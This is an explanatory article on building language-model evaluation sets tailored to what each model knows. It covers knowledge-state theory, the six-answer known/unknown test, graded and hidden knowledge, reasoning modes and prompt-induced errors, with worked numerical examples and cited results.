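# Evaluation Sets Tailored to What One Model Knows

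## Fixed question sets and sets chosen for one model

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Most benchmarks for language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) put the same questions to every model. TriviaQA, for example, uses a fixed set of questions from quiz-league websites. For some evaluations, the designers instead choose questions based on what a particular model already knows, what it gets wrong, how capable it seems or when its training data ends. Two models may therefore get different questions in an evaluation with the same name.

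The question pool is the full collection of questions a tester draws from. A fixed set contains the same questions for every model, while a tailored set contains questions chosen for one model based on its answers or training dates.

The usual score on a fixed set is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) breaks any such evaluation into three steps: select the questions, score each answer, and aggregate the scores into one number. In an ordinary benchmark, the tester selects every question, marks each answer 1 or 0, and takes the mean, whereas a tester who tailors the set to one model changes the selection step.

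*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across all the similar questions the test might have contained. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, its benchmark accuracy is 60%. If those 100 questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and generalized accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

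### Knowledge in the weights

A language model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine its output. Parametric knowledge is the information the model can produce from those weights alone, without consulting documents or a search engine. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, compared relying on it to taking a closed-book exam. They trained Google's T5 models to answer questions, then tested them without any supporting text. The smallest model, with 220 million weights, scored 29% on TriviaQA, and the one with 11 billion scored 50%.

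A wrong answer in such an exam does not prove that the information is missing, so a claim about what a model knows needs a clear test of knowing. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can answer questions about it across different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the paper's 2,150 Wikipedia facts but could not recall 25–33% without reasoning first.

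### Knowledge states

The idea of describing a learner by a set of questions instead of a score comes from education. Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, trace it to their 1985 paper, which founded knowledge space theory. They doubted that competence can be measured on a scale, and they also thought standardized tests were too coarse. The SAT, a US college admission test, for example, reported scores from 200 to 800 in steps of ten, which allows 61 possible results.

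Their theory starts from a domain Q, the set of all items in a subject, where an item is a type of problem such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients. A student's knowledge state is the subset of Q that the student has mastered. Some subsets are not feasible states because some items depend on others. A knowledge structure is the domain together with its feasible states, which always include the empty set and Q itself.

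One of their small examples has four items, *a* to *d*. Item *b* requires *a*, item *c* requires *b*, and *d* is independent of the others, so eight of the sixteen possible subsets are feasible states. A student in state {*a*, *b*} and a student in state {*a*, *d*} would each get two out of four on an ordinary test, but only the first is ready to learn *c*.

A learning space, the case Doignon and Falmagne use most, meets two further conditions: a student can get from a smaller state to a larger one by mastering items one at a time, and knowing more never prevents a student from learning something new. This structure makes assessment quick, because success on an advanced item is evidence about everything the item requires. Beginning algebra may have 650 items and many millions of states, but 25–35 questions, each chosen based on the earlier answers, are enough to place a student.

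The same shortcut may work less well for language models. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) defined a model's knowledge state as the set of questions it answers correctly, and compared eight models with some 18,000 students on 4,118 mathematics questions. For 72.7% of the questions students got right, they had also got every prerequisite question right. For the best model, the figure was 48.2%, although its overall accuracy was well above the students'. A language model labelled the concepts behind each question, and a manual check found its labelling about 79% accurate. The gap was much the same on the questions that passed the check.

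Cui and colleagues also asked whether a stronger model knows everything a weaker one does. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini had almost equal accuracy, 84% and 85%. The pair scored 0.38 on a scale where 0 means chance overlap and 1 means that the larger state contains the smaller. This implies that exactly one of the two models answered correctly on about 17 of every 100 questions. The states of student groups were almost perfectly nested. The comparison somewhat favors the students, since each group's state was an average over many people, which smooths out individual gaps and slips, while each model was measured individually. Still, inferring a model's state from its score, or from a few dozen answers, looks unsafe.

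For language models, a knowledge state is best defined without assuming any structure, as the set of questions in a pool whose answers a given model knows by a stated test. The result depends heavily on that test. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in six attempts out of six, and found that Llama-3.1-8B knew 31% of Natural Questions, a set of real web queries. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) puts the figure at 64% for the version of the same model trained to follow instructions. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a single evaluation outcome cannot identify a model's state, because different conditions can produce the same visible behaviour.

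A model's knowledge of a question can be classified more finely than yes or no. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the questions in each dataset, separately for each model, into correct knowledge, incorrect knowledge and no relevant knowledge. The last category covers questions the model declines to answer.

### Four ways to tailor a set

A hypothetical model is tested on a pool of 100 trivia questions and answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. For simplicity, one correct answer counts as knowing. Twenty of the questions concern events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The tester also has an estimate of how hard each question is, based on earlier models' results.

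| Questions kept | Number | Correct when first asked |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pool (fixed set) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| What the model knows | 60 | 60 (100%) |
| What it gets wrong | 40 | 0 (0%) |
| What is near its ability | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| What postdates its training | 20 | 4 (20%) |

The scores of 100% and 0% follow from how the questions were chosen, so they provide no information. These sets become useful only when the tester changes something and asks the questions again.

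Suppose the model answers only 54 of the 60 known questions correctly with a new prompt. It has lost 10% of the questions it could answer before, and ignorance cannot easily explain the loss. Simhi and colleagues built sets of this kind for three models of similar size. Llama-3.1-8B knew 15,829 of the 24,001 questions they took from TriviaQA. They also compared which questions the models knew, using Jaccard similarity, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. It was about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions, even though the three models knew nearly the same number of questions.

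The tester might give the model a document containing the answer to each of the 40 questions it failed. If the model then gets 30 right, it can use the document in 75% of the cases where it needs one. *Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. Its filter collects eight answers per question without search and keeps only questions the model cannot solve that way, so that the model can't do well on a test of search by relying on memory. Other researchers collect failures for their own sake. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, search Wikipedia for passages similar to those a model has already failed on, to find as many errors as a budget allows.

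The 25 questions near the model's ability are the ones where its success is hardest to predict. A tester learns little from a question that the model will almost certainly get right or almost certainly get wrong. Hofmann and colleagues choose each question based on the answers so far, then estimate the model's ability using item response theory, a statistical model that places test takers and questions on the same scale. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, this method gave steadier and more valid results than random sampling with fifty times as many questions.

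The 20 late questions are meant to rule out memory. Models have different cutoffs, so the number of late questions in the same pool varies by model. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), 381 of 500 questions fall after the cutoff of DeepSeek R1, 286 after that of a Claude Sonnet model, and 123 after that of a third model, whose data runs to August 2025. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting, therefore filters questions separately for each model, and warns that a cutoff date is only a rough proxy for what a model has absorbed.

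These methods can be combined. In the invented pool, 16 of the 20 late questions are also among the 40 failures. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) keeps a question only if it postdates the model's cutoff and the model gets it wrong unaided. From a pool of 11,888, that leaves 3,551 questions for Llama-3.1 8B and 968 for GPT-5.5. The exact counts should be treated with some caution, because 3,708 questions remain for GPT-4.1 even though its cutoff is five months after Llama's. That would mean the much smaller Llama answered more of the late questions correctly.

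### Whose answers choose the questions

A set tailored to the model under test is easily confused with a set built from another model's failures. The model whose failures decide which questions enter a test is the reference model. Once those questions are chosen, every other model is tested on the same fixed set, which is slanted toward questions the reference model got wrong.

Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly, and 40 of those are the same questions. If a tester keeps only the 40 questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, because B answers 20 of them correctly. Using B as the reference model instead reverses the scores. Both models do equally well on the full pool, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of reference model. That choice can also affect how other models score. Song and colleagues found that most models did well on the sets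 they had built from the failures of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini but struggled on the one built from DeepSeek-V3's.

Another design uses the same questions for every model but scores each model's answers against what that model takes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) do this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model neutrally what it takes to be true, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say otherwise, and compare the two statements. A model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is inaccurate but not dishonest.

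As a compromise, the tester can keep only the questions that every model in the comparison knows. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) does this with three models on two of its datasets. All three then face the same questions, and none can fail merely from lack of knowledge. The drawback is that the question set shrinks. If each of three models knows 60 of 100 questions, the common set could have as many as 60, but would have only about 22 if their knowledge were unrelated. Adding one weak model to the comparison also changes the test for all the others.

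### What each score estimates

Accuracy on a fixed set estimates the unconditional probability that the model answers a question from the pool correctly, while a score on a tailored set estimates the conditional probability of a correct answer *given* that the question passed the filter. For the invented model, the unconditional probability is 0.60. The probability of a correct answer is 0.20 given that the question postdates training, and the probability of a correct answer under the new prompt is 0.90 given a correct answer under the old one. Calculating accuracy on the whole pool from a conditional figure also requires the results on the questions that the filter removed. The model answered 56 of the 80 earlier questions correctly, or 0.70, so weighting the late and earlier questions by their shares of the pool gives 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.60.

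The two sorts of score can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a second invented model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly under the original prompt, and 72 of those correctly under the new one. Its conditional score is 80%, below the first model's 90%, but it answers 72 questions correctly under both prompts, compared with 54 for the first model. Someone studying how consistently models give correct answers when the prompt changes would want the conditional score, while someone choosing a model to answer questions would probably want the count over the whole pool.

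Reporting results for both kinds of set takes little extra work. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts for which sources give several accounts. It reports how often a model recalls every account, both as a share of all responses and as a share of the error-free responses that recalled at least one.

### The questions at issue

The case for tailoring starts with a limitation of fixed sets, which is that a model's accuracy on them doesn't show why it answered wrongly. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate wrong answers to questions whose answers the model doesn't know from wrong answers to questions it gets right under a similar prompt. Accuracy counts both as errors, although looking up the answer might fix the first kind and better prompting the second. Experiments are needed to show whether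 testers can reliably tell the two apart, and whether they need a separate set for each model to do so.

The most obvious objection to choosing questions for one model is that it makes models harder to compare. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on making benchmarks more efficient, that adaptive tests give different models different questions, which may no longer represent the full benchmark. Statistical corrections exist, but they rest on assumptions about how questions behave across models.

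Any fixed question set that stays public for long is vulnerable to contamination, which means that a test question, its answer or its source appears in a model's training data. Choosing questions by date should help if the dates are right and enough recent questions remain for the newest models.

Choosing questions for one model may reduce or increase the number of answers needed. An adaptive test may need only a small fraction of the question pool. But finding out what a model knows can require asking it every question first. Collecting six answers to each of 24,001 TriviaQA questions, for example, means about 144,000 answers per model before the intended experiment begins.

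## Deciding whether a model knows an answer

The six-out-of-six rule in *HACK* is one way to sort a pool of questions by whether a model knows the answers. Simhi and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which are all small open models.

### The six-answer test

The prompt starts with three example questions and their answers, which show the model what form of answer to give, and ends with the question being tested. The model answers six times, using at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The first answer is greedy, so the model picks the most probable token at every step. The other five are random samples at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0.5 the model squares and rescales its computed probabilities before drawing each token, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

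A program then compares each answer with the reference answer and accepts only an exact match. A question with no matches counts as unknown, and Simhi and colleagues drop questions with one to five matches.

| Model | Pool | Known (6/6) | Dropped (1–5) | Unknown (0/6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 66.0% | 3.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 67.1% | 3.8% | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 64.6% | 3.6% | 31.8% |
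| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 30.8% | 4.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 34.5% | 5.3% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 31.1% | 4.7% | 64.2% |

Wrong answers to questions in the last column are errors from ignorance (HK−), and wrong answers to known questions under a different prompt are errors despite knowledge (HK+). The accuracy of both labels depends on how accurately the questions were sorted.

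The sorting was fairly stable. Simhi and colleagues ran eight versions of the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, varying the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the example questions. On average, two versions agreed on 92–94% of the labels, depending on the model, but the version with no example questions agreed with the others only about 80% of the time. So for roughly one question in five, whether the model is labeled as knowing the answer seems to depend on whether the prompt includes examples of how to reply.

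### Four grades of knowing

The method is based on work by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, they studied what happens when developers train a finished model further on facts that are new to it. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata database entries into questions such as "Who is X married to?" To find out which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S, they asked it each question under ten different prompts, collecting one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers per prompt. They used the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

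| Category | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right under all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sampled answer right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

The two middle categories hold 40% of the questions, whereas the middle band in *HACK* never exceeds 6%. Part of this gap probably arises because many EntityQuestions questions, such as where a place is located, have several fair answers. But the number of prompts probably matters more. With one prompt, the single greedy answer is either right or wrong, so a question can look clearly known or unknown even if its answer changes with the choice of examples. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used the same categories with 20 prompt variations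 and also found many facts in the middle categories, with 32% MaybeKnown and 5% WeaklyKnown.

The grades predict later behaviour. After further training on a natural mix of facts, PaLM 2-S correctly answered 98% of HighlyKnown test questions, 68% of MaybeKnown, 14% of WeaklyKnown and 2% of Unknown. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts to grade the questions, the trained model got more of the supposedly unknown ones right, which suggests that some of those labels were wrong. This is a reason to be wary of unknown labels based on one prompt.

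In their earlier paper on ignorance and error, Simhi and colleagues described knowledge as a spectrum. They said they kept only the two ends because the cause of an error is harder to establish in the middle, and they conceded that their sorting "may not be perfect". Keeping only the ends makes sense for a study that contrasts two kinds of error, but the results provide little evidence about facts a model knows only weakly. A change of prompt arguably matters most for those facts.

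### How much six answers can establish

If the six answers are independent draws, each with the same probability *p* of being right, the chance of passing is *p*⁶. A question that the model answers correctly 90% of the time passes with probability 0.53, one at 80% with probability 0.26, and one at 50% with probability 0.016. Of 100 questions at 90%, chance alone would put about 53 in the known set and 47 in the dropped band. Likewise, a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time has a 0.53 chance of scoring 0/6 and counting as unknown.

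A known set will therefore contain some questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, but the small size of the dropped band limits how many. For a question to enter the known set and then be missed on a seventh attempt, the model has to give six right answers followed by a wrong one, which has probability *p*⁶(1 − *p*). The probability of exactly five right answers in the first six is 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*), which is at least six times as large, and all questions with that result are in the dropped band. For Llama on TriviaQA, that band is 3.4% of the pool, so known questions missed on a seventh attempt under the same conditions should make up at most about 0.6% of the pool, or 0.9% of the known set. On Natural Questions the limit is about 2.6% of the known set. After a change of prompt, Llama's error rates on known questions were at least 5% and 11% respectively, so sampling luck can explain only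 a minor part of those errors.

The assumption of independent draws is more doubtful. The greedy answer isn't a random draw, and the low temperature makes the other five answers more likely to match it. If a question has two possible one-token answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06. The greedy answer is certain to be right, so the question passes if the other five are right too, which has a probability of about 0.74. For six independent draws at a temperature of 1, the probability would be about 0.26. Someone using the model at that temperature would still get a wrong answer one time in five.

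Asking for more answers would make the test stricter. With 20 independent answers, a question the model gets right 90% of the time would pass only 12% of the time. But sampling more answers to the same prompt would not test whether the model fails under a different one, so it seems better to divide a fixed number of answers among several prompts, as Gekhman and colleagues did. Asking the known questions again under the original prompt would also help, because it gives a baseline error rate to compare with the rate under a new prompt.

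### A check by steering

A sorting rule is hard to check directly because there is no independent record of what a model knows. Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces an answer. They averaged the activations at the last token of wrong answers, did the same for right answers, and took the difference. They added five times this difference at 48 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Because the vector isn't supposed to contain the answer to any particular question, they reason that steering can help only if the right answer is already in the weights.

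On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13–21% of errors despite knowledge and 5–7% of errors from ignorance, across the three models and four kinds of prompt. It did little damage to answers that were already right. On Natural Questions the gap was less consistent, with steering correcting 7–23% of errors despite knowledge and 2–7% of errors from ignorance. The gap was narrowest, at 7.3% versus 4.9%, for Gemma under a prompt that tells a story about two students taking a hard test.

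These results are good evidence that the two groups of errors really differ, but weaker evidence that they differ in what the model knows. For every error despite knowledge, the model had answered the same question correctly six times under another prompt. The right answer therefore probably ranked just below the wrong one, and many small disturbances might have restored it. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show how much of the effect depends on the vector's direction. Steering also left about four-fifths of the errors despite knowledge uncorrected, so when it fails to correct an error, that is not a sign that the model lacks the answer.

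If the unknown set contained only facts missing from the weights, and steering worked only on facts present in them, the second figure should be zero. There are several likely reasons why it isn't:

- Some questions with a low but real success rate score 0/6 by chance.
- Exact matching can reject a right answer in an unexpected form.
- Steering changes the answer, and a changed answer is sometimes right by luck, especially when there are few plausible options.
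- The model may hold some facts that it almost never produces unaided.

Simhi and colleagues took the small improvement as a sign that the field needs better ways to detect knowledge.

### Facts that depend on how one asks

The six-answer test uses one wording of each question, whereas Calderon and colleagues vary both wording and direction, and require most of a model's eight answers to each version to be right. Wording turned out to matter little. In 104 statistical comparisons of wordings close to Wikipedia's with more natural ones, they found no significant difference. (They compared overall distributions of scores, so individual facts could still have flipped both ways.)

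The direction of the question mattered more. A model may correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. With multiple-choice options, the reversed questions were no harder.

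Whether a model "knows" a fact can depend on the direction in which a dataset's author asked about it. This is a serious problem for claims about which facts a model knows, but a smaller one for a tailored set, because the tester usually needs to know only whether the model can answer a particular question. Testers should describe the result as a set of questions the model can answer, rather than a set of facts it knows.

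The label "unknown" looks less reliable, at least for the strongest models. In Calderon and colleagues' data, failures to recall an encoded fact accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of Wikipedia pages in the sample, close to the 99.5% for the most-read fifth. Without reasoning, though, it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 85% of the popular ones. A 0/6 score from such a model would often mean that it had encoded the fact but failed to recall it. The label is more plausible for small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion weights failed to encode 85% of the facts, though the 27-billion version failed on only 23%.

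### Hidden knowledge

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model can hold an answer that it practically never gives. Their definition of knowledge doesn't depend on any single answer. For each question, they collect right and wrong candidate answers, score every candidate using information from the model, and compute

*K* = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

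A model has full knowledge of the answer when *K* = 1. *K* depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, such as the probability of producing the answer or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Internal scores come from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. Hidden knowledge is the amount by which internal *K* exceeds the best external *K*.

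One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking by the probability of producing each answer got three pairs right (*K* = 0.375), asking the model whether each answer was correct got five (0.625), and the probe got all eight.

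Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions each, covering spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. Internal knowledge exceeded external knowledge by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions, or about one in six of those the model had failed 1,000 times. The six-answer test would almost certainly have classified the model as not knowing these answers.

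Luck probably doesn't explain most of these cases. The spouse questions had more than 200 candidates each on average, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. It is harder to rule out that the probe recognized something other than correctness, such as the difference between a real person and a name the model had made up. The researchers tried to limit this by training the probe on right and wrong answers the model itself had produced to questions whose answers it mostly seemed to know.

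Whether hidden knowledge should count depends on the purpose of the test. For a test of search or document use, an answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts should be labelled "unknown", because it doesn't help the user. That label is wrong for a study of why models err, since better training or decoding might bring the answer out. Picking the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%, and accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

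### Guesses and marking errors

Requiring six right answers protects against guesses that vary. If a model guesses at random and is right 30% of the time, it passes with probability 0.3⁶, or less than 0.001. The protection disappears when the model makes the same guess each time. Suppose a model answers "rock" whenever it has no information about a musician, and 30% of the musicians in the pool play rock. All six answers will agree, and 30% of those questions will enter the known set. A low temperature makes identical guesses more likely.

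Gekhman and colleagues' 2024 figures suggest that how well a model appears to know an answer depends heavily on the type of question. For "What type of music does X play?", only 3% of the questions were HighlyKnown, but 71% were in the two middle categories, as one might expect if the model were choosing among a few common genres. For "Who is X married to?", 22% were HighlyKnown and 35% were in the middle. *Inside-Out* avoids questions with few possible answers for this reason. TriviaQA has no such filter. One of the *HACK* examples of an error despite knowledge is the question of which ocean contains the Java Trench. Mistral correctly answered the Indian Ocean, then answered the Pacific under a different prompt. With so few oceans to choose from, the first answer may have been a stable guess.

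A looser rule that counted any right answer as knowledge would credit more lucky guesses, and it would become easier to pass as the number of attempts grew. In *Inside-Out*, at least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44% of the questions, but the greedy answer was right for only 21%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model may have been guessing in many of these cases.

Exact matching can also mark correct answers wrong. Simhi and colleagues checked 40 answers it had marked wrong and found one that was essentially right. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 13%. In the 2024 study, Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 such answers and found ten that weren't really wrong: six were paraphrases, and four were more or less specific than the reference answer.

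*Inside-Out* reports a figure that looks far worse, with exact matching recognizing only 19–40% of the right answers, depending on the type of question. The two results are compatible because they have different denominators. For the spouse questions, exact matching recognized 669 of about 3,400 right candidate answers. It marked more than 300,000 answers wrong, and fewer than 1% of those were right. The low recognition rate also somewhat exaggerates the problem for the six-answer test, because the example questions there encourage a standard form. Still, a model that always uses a variant of the reference answer will score 0/6 on a question whose answer it knows. The reference answer for the Volvo bus is "Volvo Buses", so a model that replied "Volvo" six times would fail.

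The problem is worse for models trained for conversation, because they tend to add words. In a later experiment that included such models, Simhi and colleagues allowed ten tokens per answer, then removed doubtful cases, including synonyms, near-matches and missing answers, from the errors made despite knowledge. This discarded 10–45% of those errors. They describe the filter as very harsh, so not all the discarded cases were marking mistakes, but exact matching alone was clearly not good enough in this experiment.

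The five-token limit probably does little harm by itself. Simhi and colleagues used only questions whose reference answers fit within five tokens, and limits of 10 and 20 tokens gave similar labels. However, the limit excludes questions that need a longer answer.

### Models that reason before answering

The five-token limit prevents newer reasoning models from writing out intermediate text before they answer. Such text can help even with simple facts, which don't need to be worked out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models that can run with reasoning on or off, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both datasets, and in some cases nearly doubled it, so it produced correct answers that repeated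 sampling without it did not.

Part of the gain came from extra computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy was 26% on one dataset and 55% on the other, compared with 21% and 46% with reasoning off. The rest of the gain seems to come from recalling related facts, which make the answer easier to retrieve. But invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

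Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped reasoning models recover 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. The second figure may include inferences and educated guesses, so the researchers never allowed reasoning when measuring what a model encodes. Even with reasoning on, a model may not recall everything it knows. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling GPT-OSS-20B, which already reasons, to think step by step raised its recall by a further 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions.

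A reasoning model therefore has at least two known sets, one with reasoning on and one with it off, and testers need to say which mode they used. The safest choice is the mode they will use in the later test. If testers collect "unknown" questions with reasoning off, then provide documents and switch reasoning on, they will credit the documents with some improvement that came from the model's own memory.

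## Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Sorting questions by whether a model knows the answers is worth the trouble mainly if it changes what someone does about the wrong answers. Simhi and colleagues think it does, and their papers contain the most developed argument for building question sets model by model:

1. Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge need different remedies.
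2. A fixed set marks both simply as wrong.
3. Models differ in what they know and in which known questions they get wrong anyway.
4. Testers should therefore build a separate set for each model.

The evidence for the first three claims is uneven, and the fourth doesn't quite follow from them.

### How often a mild change of prompt causes errors

To find errors despite knowledge, Simhi and colleagues took the questions a model had answered correctly six times out of six and asked them again under a new prompt. In *HACK*, they used four kinds of prompt:

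- **Truthful:** one of ten instructions to be accurate.
- **Persona:** a request for help in the voice of a character, such as a nervous grandmother or a bartender.
- **Alice-Bob:** the story about two students taking a hard test. Half marks are enough to pass, and Bob, who has to answer, is the weaker student. The text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
- **Realistic:** ten prompts from a set of 56. Most of the set consists of versions of one careful instruction to a "knowledgeable assistant", and a few are ordinary requests for help.

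The table gives the share of known questions that each model then got wrong.

| Model | Pool | Realistic | Truthful | Persona | Alice-Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | TriviaQA | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 5.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 4.9% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Natural Questions | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 10.6% | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% |
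| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% |

These rates are well above what sampling luck in the six-answer test could produce. But the content of the prompt matters surprisingly little. An instruction to be accurate caused nearly as many errors as a story that excuses poor work. This may be because all four kinds of prompt contain only one example question and answer, whereas the six-answer test uses three. Testing a plain prompt with one example would show how many of the errors come from having fewer examples alone.

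The 2024 paper includes a harsher prompt, which Simhi and colleagues call snowballing. It begins with three wrong question-and-answer pairs, such as one attributing *Romeo and Juliet* to Jane Austen. Error rates rose to 11–24% with this prompt. It seems wrong to treat all of these errors as failures to use knowledge, because a model that continues the pattern of its examples will answer incorrectly.

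Errors despite knowledge were a small share of these models' errors. Under the truthful prompts, Llama made 842 such errors on TriviaQA, and it had failed another 7,356 questions in all six attempts. Assuming it would fail those again, about 10% of the errors in the two groups were despite knowledge. On Natural Questions, the figure was about 5%.

### Whether the two kinds need different remedies

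In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues tested a simple remedy, a sentence telling the model to be entirely factual and precise, whatever problems the text might contain. They measured the gain on 500 errors of each kind for every combination of model, dataset and prompt type. Accuracy rose by 9–51 percentage points on errors despite knowledge and by 1–3 points on errors from ignorance. For errors despite knowledge, both the smallest and the largest gains came with the snowballing prompts. With the milder prompts, the gain was 17–35 points.

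The gap appears in all 24 comparisons, so the two groups clearly behave differently. Whether the added sentence is a remedy is less clear. The truthful prompts are already paraphrases of an instruction to be entirely factual and precise, and adding a second instruction of the same kind corrected 17–34% of the errors made under the first. As with steering, almost any change might have restored some of the right answers. An irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a useful control.

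The wording of the instruction also mattered more than Simhi and colleagues suggest. They repeated the experiment with a close paraphrase and found the same overall pattern, with gains of 8–26 points on errors despite knowledge and 1–3 points on the others. But Mistral's gain after the snowballing prompts fell from about 50 points to 16–18.

A larger percentage gain doesn't necessarily mean more corrected answers, because errors from ignorance are much more common. The table applies the gains measured on 500 questions to all of Llama's errors under the truthful prompts.

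| Pool | Kind of error | Errors | Gain | Implied corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Despite knowledge | 842 | 19.4 points | 163 |
| TriviaQA | From ignorance | 7,356 | 1.6 points | 118 |
| Natural Questions | Despite knowledge | 835 | 16.6 points | 139 |
| Natural Questions | From ignorance | 14,739 | 2.0 points | 295 |

The last figure is rough, since a gain of two points on 500 questions is only ten answers. The six-answer test probably also mislabelled some of the corrected questions as unknown. Still, on Natural Questions, the instruction may have corrected more "ignorance" errors than errors the model made despite knowing the answer.

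The experiment also doesn't test whether the added sentence makes answers wrong that were already right. Llama gave 14,987 right answers on TriviaQA under the truthful prompts. If the added sentence made 2% of them wrong, that would cancel the whole gain.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting false answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They repeated questions the model had answered wrongly, varying the wording, instructions and decoding settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation.

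The seven methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations and an even larger share of semantic illusions. No other group of methods corrected many confabulations. A developer with the resources to look up every answer may therefore not need to tell the two kinds of error apart, although doing so could avoid unnecessary searches.

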